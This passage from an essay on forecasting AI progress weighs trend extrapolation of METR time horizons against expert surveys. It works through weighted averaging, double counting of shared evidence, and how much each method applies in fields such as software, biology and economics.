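Part of the recent acceleration may also have been a one-time jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures, including the time horizon. The best fit used separate trend lines for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump followed by growth two to three times as fast. A forecaster who fits one line to both kinds of model counts the jump as part of the growth rate, although it may not happen again.

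Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects more broadly that the horizon overstates what AI can do in ordinary work. OpenAI and Google have published data on the tasks AI completes inside their companies. Naam calculates that METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success, and 41 times as long as Google's.

Under the formula, this gap becomes a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if real work followed the same trend from a lower starting point, it would reach any given length 20 months later if the horizon doubles every four months, or 35 months later if it doubles every seven. That would make the dates later without undermining the method. However, Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If so, the delay keeps getting longer.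 One weakness of the comparison is that its METR-style figures are estimated from a capability index, not measured on METR's tasks.

Tests on real work support part of Naam's objection. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two that lead its capability index. A top score on an index therefore doesn't guarantee work that an employer would accept. METR found a similar weakness in its November evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

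Computing power and money set another limit. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect training compute and research staff to grow more slowly in the coming years, which would slow progress, not counting any help from AI. Some slowdown is unavoidable, because a company that spent $1 billion on a training run and tripled the budget every year would spend $243 billion on the run five years later. But these limits are a better reason to doubt an extrapolation to the 2030s than one to 2027. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year.

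### Combining a survey with a trend

A forecaster can combine surveys and trend extrapolation by turning each into a probability for the same event and taking a weighted average. Most of the work is making the probabilities comparable and choosing the weights.

The event being forecast has to match the decision. A software company that wants to stop checking AI's work line by line should look at the 80 percent horizon or a stricter one, because a system that fails half the time, as at the 50 percent horizon, still needs checking. A ministry planning for unemployment needs a forecast of when AI will be adopted, because the date when it becomes feasible will be too early. The forecast's assumptions have to match as well. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, while most survey respondents were free to allow for regulation or war.

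Surveys go out of date quickly. The AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) shifted by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and LEAP's baseline of 1.5 hours was out of date before the survey closed. A forecaster can check which of a survey's questions have since been settled, and move the remaining dates earlier if most of the results came sooner than expected. Where this isn't possible, an old survey should get less weight.

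The best guide to how much weight to give surveys and trend extrapolation is how accurate their past forecasts were on the same kind of task. Experts predicted that AI's successes in mathematics would come later than they did, but overestimated how well beginners using AI would do in a biology laboratory, so no single correction works for every task. Early scores also favor people who predicted fast progress, because they include only events that have already happened.

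Forecasters should average the answers to differently worded questions before weighing a survey against a trend extrapolation. Otherwise they could decide the result in advance by choosing either 2040 or 2057 for HLMI from the same survey.

Here is an invented example. A company wants to know whether AI will be able to complete week-long software projects with 80 percent success by the end of 2028. After these adjustments, a survey gives a 25 percent chance and a trend gives 70 percent. The company gives the survey a weight of 0.3 and the trend a weight of 0.7, because the question is about checkable software tasks and the date is close:

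0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 70 = 7.5 + 49 = 56.5

The combined chance is 56.5 percent. Other weights would give these results:

| Weight on the survey | Weight on the trend | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 25.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 38.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 47.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 56.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 65.5% |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | 70.0% |

Moving a tenth of the weight from the survey to the trend raises the combined probability by 4.5 percentage points. If the company would reorganize its teams for any chance above 50 percent, it only needs to decide whether the trend deserves a weight above about 0.56, which is (50 − 25) ÷ (70 − 25). A company that would act at 20 percent doesn't need to choose weights, since both estimates are above that.

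A trend line gives a date but no probability, so the 70 percent can't be read directly off it. One way to get a probability is to work out how far the trend could slow before missing the target. To get from 3.1 hours in April 2026 to eight hours by the end of 2027, for example, the 80 percent horizon only has to double every 15 months. The forecaster then has to judge how likely growth is to stay above that rate, which is less than half the long-run rate. The extrapolation therefore also depends on opinion, but on a narrower question than "When will AI surpass people?"

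### Counting the same evidence twice

Survey respondents read about the trends too. LEAP showed its panelists the current horizon, and their forecasts for the end of 2026 closely follow the seven-month trend. Giving weight to a survey therefore also gives some weight to the trend.

In the example, suppose the survey's 25 percent gives a weight of 0.2 to the trend's 70 percent and 0.8 to what respondents know from elsewhere. That other knowledge must then imply 13.75 percent, because 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 13.75 = 25. If the company gives the survey a weight of 0.3 and the trend 0.7, the trend's total weight is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. To bring that total down to 0.7, the company would have to lower the trend's stated weight to 0.625, and the answer would fall from 56.5 to about 53 percent. Nobody knows how much weight respondents actually give the trend, but the correction is modest for any plausible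 value.

Double counting causes much larger errors when a forecaster treats agreement as extra evidence. Suppose a survey and a trend both give 70 percent, and the forecaster would have said 50 percent without either. If the two were independent, combining them by the rules of probability would give 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 percent. If the respondents had copied the trend, the right answer would still be 70 percent. An average stays at 70 percent in both cases, which makes it the safer method when nobody knows how much the sources overlap. The same caution applies to the five methods in the November update.

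### Which domains have a trend

The procedure works best for software, because METR's series covers models released since 2019, the tasks resemble part of what programmers do, and the panel's forecasts for 2026 look too cautious. For checkable tasks in the next year or two, a weight of 0.7 or 0.8 on the trend seems reasonable. The weight should be lower for later dates, as the error in the doubling time grows, and for messier work, where Naam's gap applies.

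Mathematics has benchmark scores and a run of recent proofs, and an index of mathematics tests is one of the measures Epoch AI found to be accelerating. For problems that are already precisely stated, this evidence supports relying on the trend over any survey from before 2026. No comparable series shows whether AI is getting better at choosing which problems are worth solving.

The available trends for AI research cover only parts of the job, such as choosing experiments, and the speed of progress at one company. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, even though it was much better than earlier models at tasks whose results can be checked. Equal weights are easier to defend here than a weight of 0.7, but the combined forecast will be vague. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before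 2028. LEAP's median experts gave roughly a 20 percent chance that the panel will recognize a less demanding kind of AGI by 2039, so their chance of the harder milestone before 2028 must be far lower. These forecasts are so far apart that their average depends mostly on the weights.

In biology, models' scores on written tests form a trend that can be extrapolated, but beginners' success in the laboratory has been measured only once, in Active Site's trial of models from mid-2025. For laboratory success, a forecaster should therefore rely entirely on the survey, and keep the range wide because the forecasters surveyed expected far too much in the first trial. A second trial with 2026 models would be more useful than another survey.

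For military command and planning, there is no trend to extrapolate and no survey question about when AI will surpass people. METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, so the time horizon is some guide to cyber operations, although a well-defended network is very different from a self-contained test. Applying the software trend to campaign planning would mean assuming that skill at checkable tasks carries over to decisions whose results nobody can check. The dates security specialists gave for human-level AI are no substitute, because they are about AI in general. A planner would do better to prepare for several possible dates than to average estimates made for other questions.

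For economic growth, the forecast depends on which trend is extrapolated. Extrapolating past growth, about 2 percent a year in rich countries, suggests little change, while extrapolating the AI time horizon suggests an upheaval. The economists saw the past growth figures when they answered, so adding that trend would count it twice. The AI trend is better used to adjust the probability of rapid progress, while keeping the economists' growth forecasts for each scenario. If a forecaster raises the economists' average probability of rapid progress from 14 to 50 percent because of the trend, and reduces the probabilities of the other two scenarios in proportion, expected growth up to 2030 rises only from about 2.5 to 2.8 percent a year.

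That change is small for such a large revision. Anyone who finds it implausible disagrees with the economists about what AI would do to the economy. More data on time horizons won't settle that disagreement, but data on adoption might, because researchers can measure each year what share of work hours involves AI, long before growth figures show any effect.
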